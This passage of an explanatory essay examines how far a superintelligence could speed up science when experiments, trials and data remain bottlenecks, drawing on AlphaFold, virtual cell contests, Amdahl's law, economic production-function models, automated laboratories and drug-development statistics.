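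Simulations can help biologists choose what to measure. Covert's group compared the growth of its simulated bacteria with that of real strains that each had one disrupted gene. Where the two disagreed, the group used the model to identify enzymes whose simulated rates were probably wrong, and laboratory measurements then confirmed the new values.

### Models that learn from past measurements

Programmers can also train a model on measurements instead of programming in the underlying laws. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a contest on proteins whose measured shapes were still unpublished, its typical error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured, many after months or years of work,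 and collected in a public archive since 1971. The program also compares the sequences of related proteins, but it doesn't simulate the folding itself.

DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for each structure in the training data. For many purposes, biologists can now look up a protein's shape that would once have taken a doctoral student years to find. But Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues found in 2023 that AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from a measured structure by about 1.0 ångström, while two measurements of the same protein in different crystals differed by about 0.6. They concluded that the predictions were excellent hypotheses but did not replace experiments, particularly for details such as how a drug sits in a pocket of the protein.

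Weather forecasting has an even better archive. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast (2023) on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute, and it beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, published a year later, produces a range of possible forecasts for the next fifteen days and beat its conventional counterpart on 97% of measures. Kelly's third step hardly slows this work, because researchers can test a model on thousands of past days in the archive and on each new day's weather. The forecasts still have to start from fresh observations, and chaos limits them as it limits any other forecast.

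A 2025 experiment by Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues shows how much such models depend on the contents of the archive. They removed every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above from a weather model's training data, and the trained model could not forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other oceans.

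Robots learn in simulators for a different reason, which is that real practice is slow and breaks things. In 2023 a team led by the University of Zurich reported that its drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The team had trained Swift's control program in a simulator, where it made about 100 million decisions in less than an hour. The team also recorded some real flights and used them to correct small errors in the simulator's predictions of the drone's motion and sensor readings.

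Engineers can sometimes work without measuring an unknown quantity. When OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube in 2019, it randomly varied the friction, the cube's size and many other properties of the simulation, so the hand learned movements that worked across the whole range. After about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the real hand solved the cube 60% of the time, but only 20% of the time from the hardest starting positions. The same approach would work for the protein in the cell if one treatment were best whether the protein lasted minutes or hours, but it fails when the right choice depends on the unmeasured quantity.

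### Virtual cells

A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a living cell will respond to an intervention. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, began a yearly contest for such models. For the first contest, it reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, across about 300,000 human stem cells and measured how active the other genes became. Contestants saw some of the results and had to predict the rest. They could also train their models on an atlas of more than half a billion cells.

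Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines. Almost all had a higher average error than the baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures. The winners combined a neural network with simple statistics from the training data because they found that AI alone did not reliably beat the statistics. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes how the company ranked near the top with regression, a much older and simpler statistical method.

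Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VCBench*, tested six such models against three baselines, and the complex models did not consistently do better. In one test on blood donors whose cells were unlike those in the training data, every model's predictions correlated with the real changes at above 0.9. Yet the 50 genes that a model predicted would change most overlapped with the true 50 by only about 35%. With new drugs, two models got the direction of change right for about 81% of the affected genes but predicted changes less than a third of the real size. A simple linear model got the overall size about right but the direction right only 49% of the time, no better than chance. A biologist could not rely on any of these models to find out which genes a drug affects and how strongly.

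The second contest was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in six types of cell without seeing any such results from those cells. This is closer to what biologists need, since many diseased or rare cells will not grow in a dish. It also means that a virtual cell is most useful where its predictions are hard to check. A team scored 0 if it predicted the same average response to every gene, and 1 if it did as well as a repeat of the real experiment. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese article on the results, reports that the winner scored 0.4399, less than halfway between those two marks, and the runner-up scored 0.3348.

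Even that score depended on earlier experiments of almost the same kind. Other laboratories had already turned down 277 of the 300 genes in one widely studied cell line, and 298 of them in two others. The top five teams all started from such measurements and adjusted them for the new cells, but not by enough. According to DeepTech深科技, Arc's analysis of ten leading models found that their predictions for different cell types had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the real responses had a similarity of 0.55. The models also tended to predict too many effects. The winning model typically predicted that about 500 genes would change, when the real number was between 22 and 44.

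The winner, the sequencing company Illumina (2026), credited its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge set of its own experiments on more than 200 cell lines. Its lead of 0.105 over the runner-up was about five times the gap between second and seventh place, which suggests the extra data mattered, although Illumina's methods were different too. But the runner-up, a team of two independent researchers with no laboratory, carefully combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies. Most teams evidently learned less from the existing data than they could have, and a superintelligence would presumably learn even more than the runner-up did.

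AI agents have already started on this. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents work on the contest for 34 days with occasional short instructions from people. The agents' score on the practice cells rose from 0.104 to 0.234, compared with 0.071 for the median team, at a cost of about $7,700. The contest allowed only two official scores a day, so the agents built their own imitation of the scoring and ran 4,550 trials on it. The first version gave scores three times too high and hardly tracked the official ones (a correlation of 0.24). The agents compared their scores with official results and found, for instance, that their stand-in cells came from much less noisy measurements than the contest's. Later versions reached a correlation of 0.88. The imitation saved a great deal of time, but only because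 the agents kept correcting it against official scores, 47 in all.

### Fewer experiments, or earlier ones

A simulation can replace an experiment when scientists know the rules, have measured the inputs and are asking about something close to what they have already tested. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the last in 1992. For the next three decades, its weapons laboratories vouched for the existing bombs using supercomputers, the records of those tests and smaller experiments that set off no nuclear explosion. The laboratories would have had much less confidence in a radically new design.

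A model that is too unreliable to replace an experiment can still rank candidates for testing, and it can be useful even if it misses most of the ones that work. Suppose 10 compounds out of 10,000 would work against a disease, and a model places three of them in its top 100. A chemist who tests those 100 will find three that work. If she picked compounds at random, she would have to test about 3,000 to expect as many. The ranking doesn't make any single test faster, though, so if she had robots that could test all 10,000 at once, it would save her money but hardly any time.

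Learned models such as AlphaFold and the virtual cells still depend on experiments, but much of that work can be done before anyone asks the question, often with many experiments at a time. The model can then answer in minutes. A superintelligence would start with all the existing data, and could quickly add more where experiments take only a few days in a dish. It could not do the same for ageing. To predict how a treatment at 40 affects people at 80, a model would need records of people who had that treatment forty years ago, or an earlier sign that somebody had shown to be a reliable predictor of the outcome.

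## How waiting for experiments limits a fast thinker

Where neither old records nor simulations can answer a question, a superintelligence would have to run an experiment and wait for the result. Thinking a thousand times as fast would then make its research less than a thousand times as fast. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law. For a research project, it says that

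S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the project's time that people spend thinking, s is how many times faster the thinking becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole project gets done. The rest of the time, 1 − p, is waiting, which takes as long as before.

Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting. A mind that thinks a thousand times as fast would finish the thinking in about three days but still wait a year, so the speedup would be S = 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. If the project had five years of each, S would be 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), slightly less than 2. Even infinitely fast thinking could not raise S above 10 in the first case or 2 in the second. Most of the gain comes from the first hundredfold increase in speed. In the first case, a mind a hundred times as fast would finish only about a month later than one a thousand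 times as fast.

Nobody has a good estimate of p for science as a whole. Scientists often plan their next experiment while the current one is running, so planning faster wouldn't save time in those cases. They also spend months preparing samples, repairing equipment and applying for grants, which is neither thinking nor waiting for an experiment to finish.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that waiting for experiments limits a fast thinker. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* describes a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the shopper still spends an hour in the shop, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. They think the comparison overstates the problem, because a researcher can often think of a way to avoid or shorten an experiment.

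### Fewer rounds and shorter ones

Amdahl's formula assumes that the waiting time is fixed, but a researcher can choose which experiments to wait for. *Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experimentation: running each experiment faster, running it more efficiently, running many in parallel, and choosing the most useful ones. Its example of parallel work is a machine that transfers 23 nanolitres of each of 1,536 compounds at once and measures how each compound's effect varies with dose. It suggests that warehouses of such machines could run hundreds of millions of experiments at the same time.

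Smaller experiments are cheaper, and some are also faster. *Think Twice* suggests that a physicist could drop a grain of diamond the size of a cell inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Fall time grows with the square root of the height, so a fall of one millimetre takes 14 milliseconds, compared with 3.4 seconds from the top of the 56-metre tower. Shrinking an experiment can speed up chemistry much more, because the time a molecule takes to drift through still water grows with the square of the distance. A small molecule needs about 14 hours to drift one centimetre but only about five seconds to drift a tenth of a millimetre. However, a human cell takes about a day to divide in either a large flask or a tiny droplet.

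Kelly is right that slow cells limit some experiments, but a superintelligence might not need those experiments. *Think Twice* argues that he is wrong to assume that ending ageing requires a full understanding of how cells age. It might be enough to repair the damage faster than it builds up, much as a mechanic can replace worn brake pads without studying how they wear. This could make many experiments unnecessary, but someone would still have to test whether the treated people live longer.

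Yudkowsky and Soares suggest other ways to avoid waiting, such as replacing a slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If each quick test is right 70% of the time and the tests' errors are independent, the majority result of 21 tests is right about 97% of the time. But if all 21 use the same strain of mouse, and that strain breaks down the drug differently than people do, they are all likely to be wrong together.

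Another suggestion is to make several changes in one experiment and use superior analysis to untangle the results. Other suggestions are a single bacterium that carries the genes for every drug the superintelligence wants to make, and bacteria that take instructions by radio. Such bacteria might save many trips to the laboratory, if anyone could build them, but they would not make a drug work faster in a patient.

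People already think harder when trials are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programmers release software that doesn't quite work and repair it later, while the designers of a space probe try to get everything right before launch and pack as many experiments on board as they can. But the designers still test the probe on the ground, spending months or years shaking, heating and freezing it.

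Sometimes an engineer can build something that works whichever theory is true. In 1977 engineers launched a GPS test satellite with a device that could correct its atomic clock for the effects of relativity. They left the device off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by almost exactly the amount Einstein's theory predicts, and switched it on. They still ran the experiment, but they didn't have to build another satellite after seeing the result. Yudkowsky and Soares say, slightly inaccurately, that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not.

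The Manhattan Project hedged in a similar way at far greater expense. In 1942 its planners did not know which of five methods would produce material for a bomb, so they started work on all five. *Think Twice* guesses that innovation went three to four times as fast during the Second World War as before it, thanks to more money, scientists and motivation, and argues that an AI could use the same means. The guess is probably too high, because its examples include radar and jet aircraft, which engineers had working before the war began. But the war shows that governments can save time by paying for several approaches at once, most of which they may not need.

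Together, these methods can save a lot of time. Suppose the five years of waiting in the evenly divided project consist of 20 three-month experiments, run one after another. Each row of the table adds one improvement to those above it.

| Improvement | Waiting | Whole project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 3 months | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinking a thousand times as fast | 20 × 3 months | 5 years | 2 |
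| Better choices, so that half the experiments are enough | 10 × 3 months | 2.5 years | 4 |
| Two experiments at a time | 5 × 3 months | 15 months | 8 |
| A test that takes one month | 5 × 1 month | 5 months | 24 |

With the shorter wait, the same mind, thinking a thousand times as fast, makes the project 24 times as fast instead of twice as fast. But this requires shortening every experiment. Suppose instead that the five years of waiting consist of twelve three-month experiments and a final trial that has to follow patients for two years. The same improvements cut the twelve experiments from three years to three months, but the project still takes 27 months, which is only 4.4 times as fast. Almost all of any further gain would have to come from shortening the trial.

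### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares give the Human Genome Project as an example of people noticing bottlenecks and removing them. They write that it was supposed to take 15 years and $3 billion but finished two years early and $300 million under budget. According to them, scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment.

The supplement's timing of the main advance is slightly wrong. The Human Genome Project ended in 2003, but its scientists reported in 2001 that they had gone from covering about 10% of the genome to more than 90% in roughly fifteen months. They spent much of the remaining time closing gaps and correcting errors. The corrected timing supports the argument at least as well, because it makes the burst of progress even shorter.

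Sequencing is unusually easy to speed up in this way, though. Laboratories cut the genome into fragments and could read each one without waiting for the results of another, so more machines meant faster progress. Even so, the methods of the time could not sequence about 8% of the genome, much of it highly repetitive, and researchers did not publish a complete sequence until 2022. A long drug trial can't be divided up like a genome, because giving a drug to a thousand patients for two days each doesn't show what it does to one patient over five years.

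### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei's 2024 essay is about "powerful AI", by which he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much faster or better a task gets done when more intelligence is added and nothing else changes. His example is an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots.

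Amodei names five factors that would limit a fast-thinking AI. Physical processes take time, since cells have to grow and experiments often have to follow one another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than they can test. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. People impose constraints through their laws, habits and governments. Finally, nobody can break physical laws. Amodei expects these factors to hold AI back a great deal at first, but he expects it to find ways around many of them over time, for instance by developing cell tests that replace animal tests, or by helping to build a bigger particle accelerator.

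For biology, he predicts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress. CRISPR and genome sequencing are examples. He thinks that more talent could increase the rate of discovery tenfold or more. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that they result from skill rather than a long random search. Many of the projects were small and neglected, so money was not the main constraint. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on them at the same time.

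This is reasonable evidence that talent matters, but weak evidence for a factor of ten. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money, better students and a bigger laboratory, all of which help with the next. The discoveries also depend on one another more than Amodei suggests. CAR-T therapy, another of his examples, reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Doctors could not offer it until other researchers had found good ways to put new genes into human cells.

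Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would require progress at a hundred times the normal rate or more, but he treats them differently because of latency, the time between starting an experiment and having its result. He thinks researchers have to go through a certain number of rounds of experiments and equipment design, each with its own delay, but could run a huge number of projects side by side. Suppose every new treatment needs three rounds of a year each. If a superintelligence starts a thousand projects together, it will have no treatments after one year and could have a thousand after three.

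This delay affects Amodei's forecast for ageing. He thinks people may live to 150, but notes that researchers might achieve this within the five to ten years of his forecast without yet knowing it. He guesses that they most need a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would let them judge a treatment without waiting for people to grow old.

His forecast for cancer goes further than the trend he bases it on. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and he concludes that humanity was already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100. The reduction of 95% or more that he thinks possible would take about 148 years, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of progress at the present rate.

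Amodei has kept to his timetable. In 2024 he wrote that, if powerful AI came early, the world could see these achievements in 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Amodei now expects AI to help cure most diseases within five to ten years, which gives the same dates. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), he also told the American programme *60 Minutes* that medicine could advance ten times as fast and that AI might eventually double the human lifespan.

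Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident there are no ways to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks he lists. Amodei doesn't claim that there are none, but he gives no argument for why finding them should take years instead of months. He also assumes that AI more powerful than the kind he describes would add less than one might expect, because the same bottlenecks would limit it. A superintelligence might find a quick test for ageing that his Nobel-level AI scientists would miss, though nobody knows whether such a test exists.

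Others think Amodei underrates the bottlenecks. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that ideas from his "country of geniuses" would still be hard to put into practice, and notes that there are already far more researchers than there used to be. By one estimate, US research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, but the economy has not grown faster as a result. This is a good reason to doubt that more researchers automatically mean more progress, though it is weaker evidence about researchers much more capable than today's.

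### When thinking is a poor substitute for experiments

Economists describe how inputs combine by using a production function, a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. One of the most common has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For research that uses thinking (T) and experiments (E) with equal weights, it is

Y = (½ × T^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is the rate of progress and ρ, which is at most 1, determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1% and the user keeps costs as low as possible. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper compared with experiments and σ is 0.5, a laboratory will use about 0.5% more thinking per experiment.

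When T and E both equal 1, Y is also 1. If ρ is negative and T then grows without limit while E stays at 1, T^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ).

| ρ | Elasticity σ | Progress with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10.4 times | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 times | 3.8 times | 4 times |
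| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

The figures for ρ = −1 match those from Amdahl's law for the evenly divided project. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no ceiling. Small differences in ρ therefore matter a great deal, and they are hard to measure. The ceiling is also proportional to E, so a superintelligence that found a way to run ten times as many useful experiments would raise every ceiling in the table tenfold.

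### Bottlenecks in research

The economist Benjamin Jones compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors, most of which lead to broom closets and a few to palaces. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (Jones, 2026), he says each human expert knows only a short stretch of the corridor. Scientists who move far from their own field tend to do worse work, and this penalty has grown since the 1970s. AI can draw on every field at once. For example, Google DeepMind's program GNoME proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people knew before. But a promising material is often the start of a research project, and somebody still has to make it, test it and find a use for it.

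Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function to estimate how much the tasks AI cannot do would hold it back. This depends on what share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In his main example, he sets the substitution parameter ρ to −1 and assumes that a third of research spending goes on everything except people, such as equipment and materials. He also assumes that machines become infinitely productive.

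| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Progress per dollar |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that do not need people | 1.44 times |
| All the tasks that do not need people | 2.25 times |
| Those, and a quarter of the tasks that people now do | 4 times |
| Those, and 90% of the tasks that people now do | 225 times |

An AI that can do nearly every task fairly well may therefore be more useful than one that can do only a few brilliantly. Jones calculates that AI would have to take over about half of the research tasks people do before progress could become ten times as fast, however well it did them. He concludes that if more than half of those tasks cannot be done on a computer, Amodei's country of geniuses would not produce a tenfold gain.

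Amodei could reply that his AI would not be limited to work on a computer, since he imagines it directing robots and human assistants. On that assumption, Jones's own formula gives a figure close to Amodei's. If AI did all of researchers' current work infinitely well while equipment and materials stayed unchanged, a third of the original costs would remain, and progress per dollar would be (1/3)^(−2) = 9 times as fast. The two therefore disagree less about the effect of bottlenecks than about how much of a researcher's work AI can take over.

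Neither figure is precise, because nobody has measured ρ for thinking and experiments. Jones's −1 is the estimate for the median field in an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But that study looked at how researchers of different ability combine in a team, which may be quite different from how ideas combine with experiments. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times as fast.

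His model also measures progress per dollar, not per year. When one task becomes cheaper, a laboratory can spend the savings on the others. Infinite productivity at tasks that account for a third of spending therefore makes progress 2.25 times as fast in his model. Under Amdahl's law, eliminating tasks that take up a third of the time would make it only 1.5 times as fast. A laboratory can spend its savings on running more trials at once, but not on shortening a trial that must last five years, so the model may overestimate the speed of progress on diseases that develop slowly.

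### Weak links in the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links", and assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, which makes the links weaker than in any row of the CES table above. The software industry is about 2% of the American economy. With that elasticity, if AI did all of the industry's work with infinite productivity, national income would rise by less than 2%. If it did the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, income would rise by less than a fifth.

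National income is a poor measure of how many problems a superintelligence has solved, though. A cheap pill that cured cancer would spare millions of people suffering, but it could reduce measured income at first by leaving hospitals with less to do. The economy's weak links also need not hold up the search for that pill. Jones and Tonetti list running a kindergarten and playing professional sport among the work that people may keep for decades, and a cancer laboratory needs neither.

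Their best evidence for weak links comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but the share of income that goes to computers in American business has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3%. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, businesses would presumably have bought so much of it that its share rose. Charles Jones explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This explains well why past computers did not transform science, but it is a weaker argument about a superintelligence, which could choose the hypotheses itself.

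Jones and Tonetti also let AI speed up the invention of better machines, which then automate more work. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite in their model shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, and the model leaves out whatever would stop growth before then. But it shows that weak links can delay explosive growth without preventing it.

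The historical half of their work relies on ChatGPT, which they asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. Those estimates imply that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was half as fast as estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The paper is preliminary, and its authors warn that the numbers may change.

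*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to how seriously they take weak links. Charles Jones expects rapid advances in AI to have only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that robots are improving quickly, so the weak links after 2030 will mostly be constraints like limits on energy rather than human labour.

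## Experiments in laboratories and drug trials that use AI

If AI makes thinking much faster and easier, but not experiments, scientists should end up with more ideas than they can test. Many say this is already happening. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, drew on about 15 million interactions with Google's AI, Gemini, an inventory of 2,690 specialised models such as AlphaFold, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. On average, the researchers reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, and they put most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of their work, such as running experiments and collecting data.

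If AI lets a researcher do a 50-hour week's work in 43 hours, she works about 16% faster. She may lose part of this gain because she has to check the AI's output, which in biology often means running an experiment. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time on checking.

Surveys like this can show where researchers feel held up, but not how much faster they make discoveries, because people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at timing themselves. The survey may also overrepresent keen users of AI, as Hall notes,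 because it recruited participants through online panels.

A growing backlog is hard to interpret too. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and AI raises its number of new ideas from 20 to 60 a year, so its backlog grows by 40 a year. If the extra ideas are no better than the old ones and nobody can tell which are best, the laboratory will make no more discoveries than before. It will make more discoveries from the same number of experiments if AI can also pick out the best 20 of the 60.

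Records of scientists' messages to a chatbot do not rely on memory, but they do not show the results of the work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. In the accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. This is a forecast by people who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

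### How an automated laboratory works

One way to work through a backlog is to let robots do the experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a laboratory in which GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make a protein. The method uses the protein-making machinery of broken-up bacteria, and its cost depends on the mixture of salts, sugars and other ingredients that go in with it. The work ran in a loop:

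1. People chose the goal, the ingredients and the measurement. They used a protein that glows green, so the brightness of a mixture showed how much protein it had made.
2. GPT-5 proposed a large set of mixtures.
3. Software checked that the robots could actually make them, for instance that the volumes fitted, and turned them into instructions.
4. Robots dispensed the ingredients into plates with hundreds of tiny wells, kept the plates warm while the protein formed, and measured the glow.
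5. GPT-5 received the results, analysed them and proposed the next set.

The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds of about 6,000 each. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698. People still prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and improved the procedure as the work went on. The result covers only one protein, so researchers would have to test whether the recipe works for others.

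Robots can run experiments faster than anyone can establish what the results mean. In 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days. It mixed powders, heated them, X-rayed the product, and tried another recipe if the software did not detect the intended compound. The following year, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds, whose atoms are less neatly ordered than those in the compounds the software was meant to find. The robots worked well, but the automatic analysis could not reliably distinguish new materials from known ones.

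In 2025 the nonprofit FutureHouse described Robin, a group of AI agents that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed the experiments and analysed the data, while people did all the laboratory work. The project took about two and a half months from conception to finished paper. Robin's best candidate, ripasudil, made retinal cells in a dish better at clearing away debris. But doctors in Japan already used ripasudil for glaucoma, and other researchers had linked the enzyme it blocks to macular degeneration. Finding out whether it helps patients will require a trial, which will take much longer than two and a half months.

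James Zou of Stanford, who has built virtual laboratories of AI agents, told Hall that robots can still do only a fairly limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be too expensive for most researchers. A superintelligence could presumably design cheaper and more versatile robots, but it would then have to build them.

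### What biologists did with AlphaFold's predictions

AlphaFold provides the best evidence so far of what happens when AI makes one step of research almost effortless. In July 2021, biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predicted protein structures. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that biologists have kept measuring structures at almost the same rate. They use the predictions to make the measurements easier. Biologists can decode an X-ray pattern more easily if they start from a roughly correct shape, and AlphaFold can supply that shape even for a protein unlike any measured before. By the end of the period studied, they used its predictions as a starting point for more than half of the structures they measured for such proteins.

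Hill and Stein then looked at research that builds on these structures. About 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a well-curated database already had a measured structure. AlphaFold added little for these proteins, so they can serve as a comparison group. Basic research on the other proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to this group, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. But Hill and Stein detected no rise in tests of whether small molecules bind to these other proteins, which is one of the first steps of drug discovery. The estimate is imprecise, and companies do not publish many of their tests, so the study may have missed a modest rise.

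Hill and Stein cautiously favour the explanation that knowing a protein's structure is not enough to start a drug project. Researchers first have to show, with experiments in cells and animals, that the protein plays a part in a disease. The increase in basic research suggests that biologists are now doing this work, and more drug projects may follow.

Innovation Growth Lab (2025) links 550,000 publications and almost two million researchers to AlphaFold 2, directly or indirectly. These figures measure how widely the tool has spread. They are compatible with Hill and Stein's results, because a tool can be useful to that many researchers without removing the slowest step in their work.

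### The stages of drug development

The table shows how long a new drug usually takes to develop and how often it fails. The first two rows use estimates that Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published in 2010. The other rows use averages for 2011 to 2020 from BIO, the American biotechnology trade association.

| Stage | Typical time | Share that succeed | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
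| Finding and improving a molecule that acts on a chosen target in the body | 4.5 years | 51% | Thinking, and waiting for chemists to make and test molecules |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% | Laboratory latency |
| Phase I: safety and dose, usually in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% | Waiting for participants |
| Phase II: whether the drug seems to work, usually in up to a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% | Waiting for patients |
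| Phase III: whether it really works, often in thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 58% | Waiting for patients |
| Review by a regulator | 1.3 years | 91% | Reading, questions and paperwork |

The stages add up to 16 years, and about 8% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. Estimates of that share vary with the period and the method. *Sources & Evidence* cites an estimate of 13.8%, based on more than 21,000 compounds. McKenna (2026) gives a success rate of 4.1% for cancer drugs in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

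Drug trials are slow partly because a body needs time to process a drug and develop side effects, as Teslo points out. But much of the time goes to finding hospitals, signing contracts and recruiting people who have the right disease at the right stage, so a trial can take a year and a half even if each patient takes the drug for only three months.

If AI cut the first stage from four and a half years to 18 months, about what the company Insilico Medicine needed for its best-known drug, the whole process would take 13 years instead of 16, making it about 1.2 times as fast. Even if a superintelligence could finish all the work before Phase I in an afternoon, the rest would still take ten and a half years.

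A superintelligence could save more time by choosing drugs that work. A drug that fails at the end of Phase II has been in trials for almost six years. If three such drugs for a disease fail one after another, patients wait nearly 18 years longer than if the first had worked. In Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), David Shaywitz reports that he and his co-authors modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage, and found that better success rates around Phase II would help most. Yet much of the work on AI goes into finding molecules, because that problem has plenty of data and is easier to model.

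Better choices require evidence about what goes wrong in human disease, and it is unclear how much of this evidence already exists. Scannell, who coined the term Eroom's law, warns in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that an AI trained on data from poor biological models will only produce wrong answers faster.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI seems to have made molecules safer and improved their drug-like properties, but nobody has yet shown that it makes them more likely to work. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis in which 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, far more than usual. About 40% succeeded in Phase II, which Pearlman considers in line with ordinary drugs.

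The Phase II figure rests on only ten molecules, of which four succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 12% to 74%, so AI may have halved the chance of success in Phase II or doubled it. The improvement in Phase I is better supported and worth having. If 85% of drugs passed Phase I instead of 52%, and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about 13% would reach the market instead of 8%.

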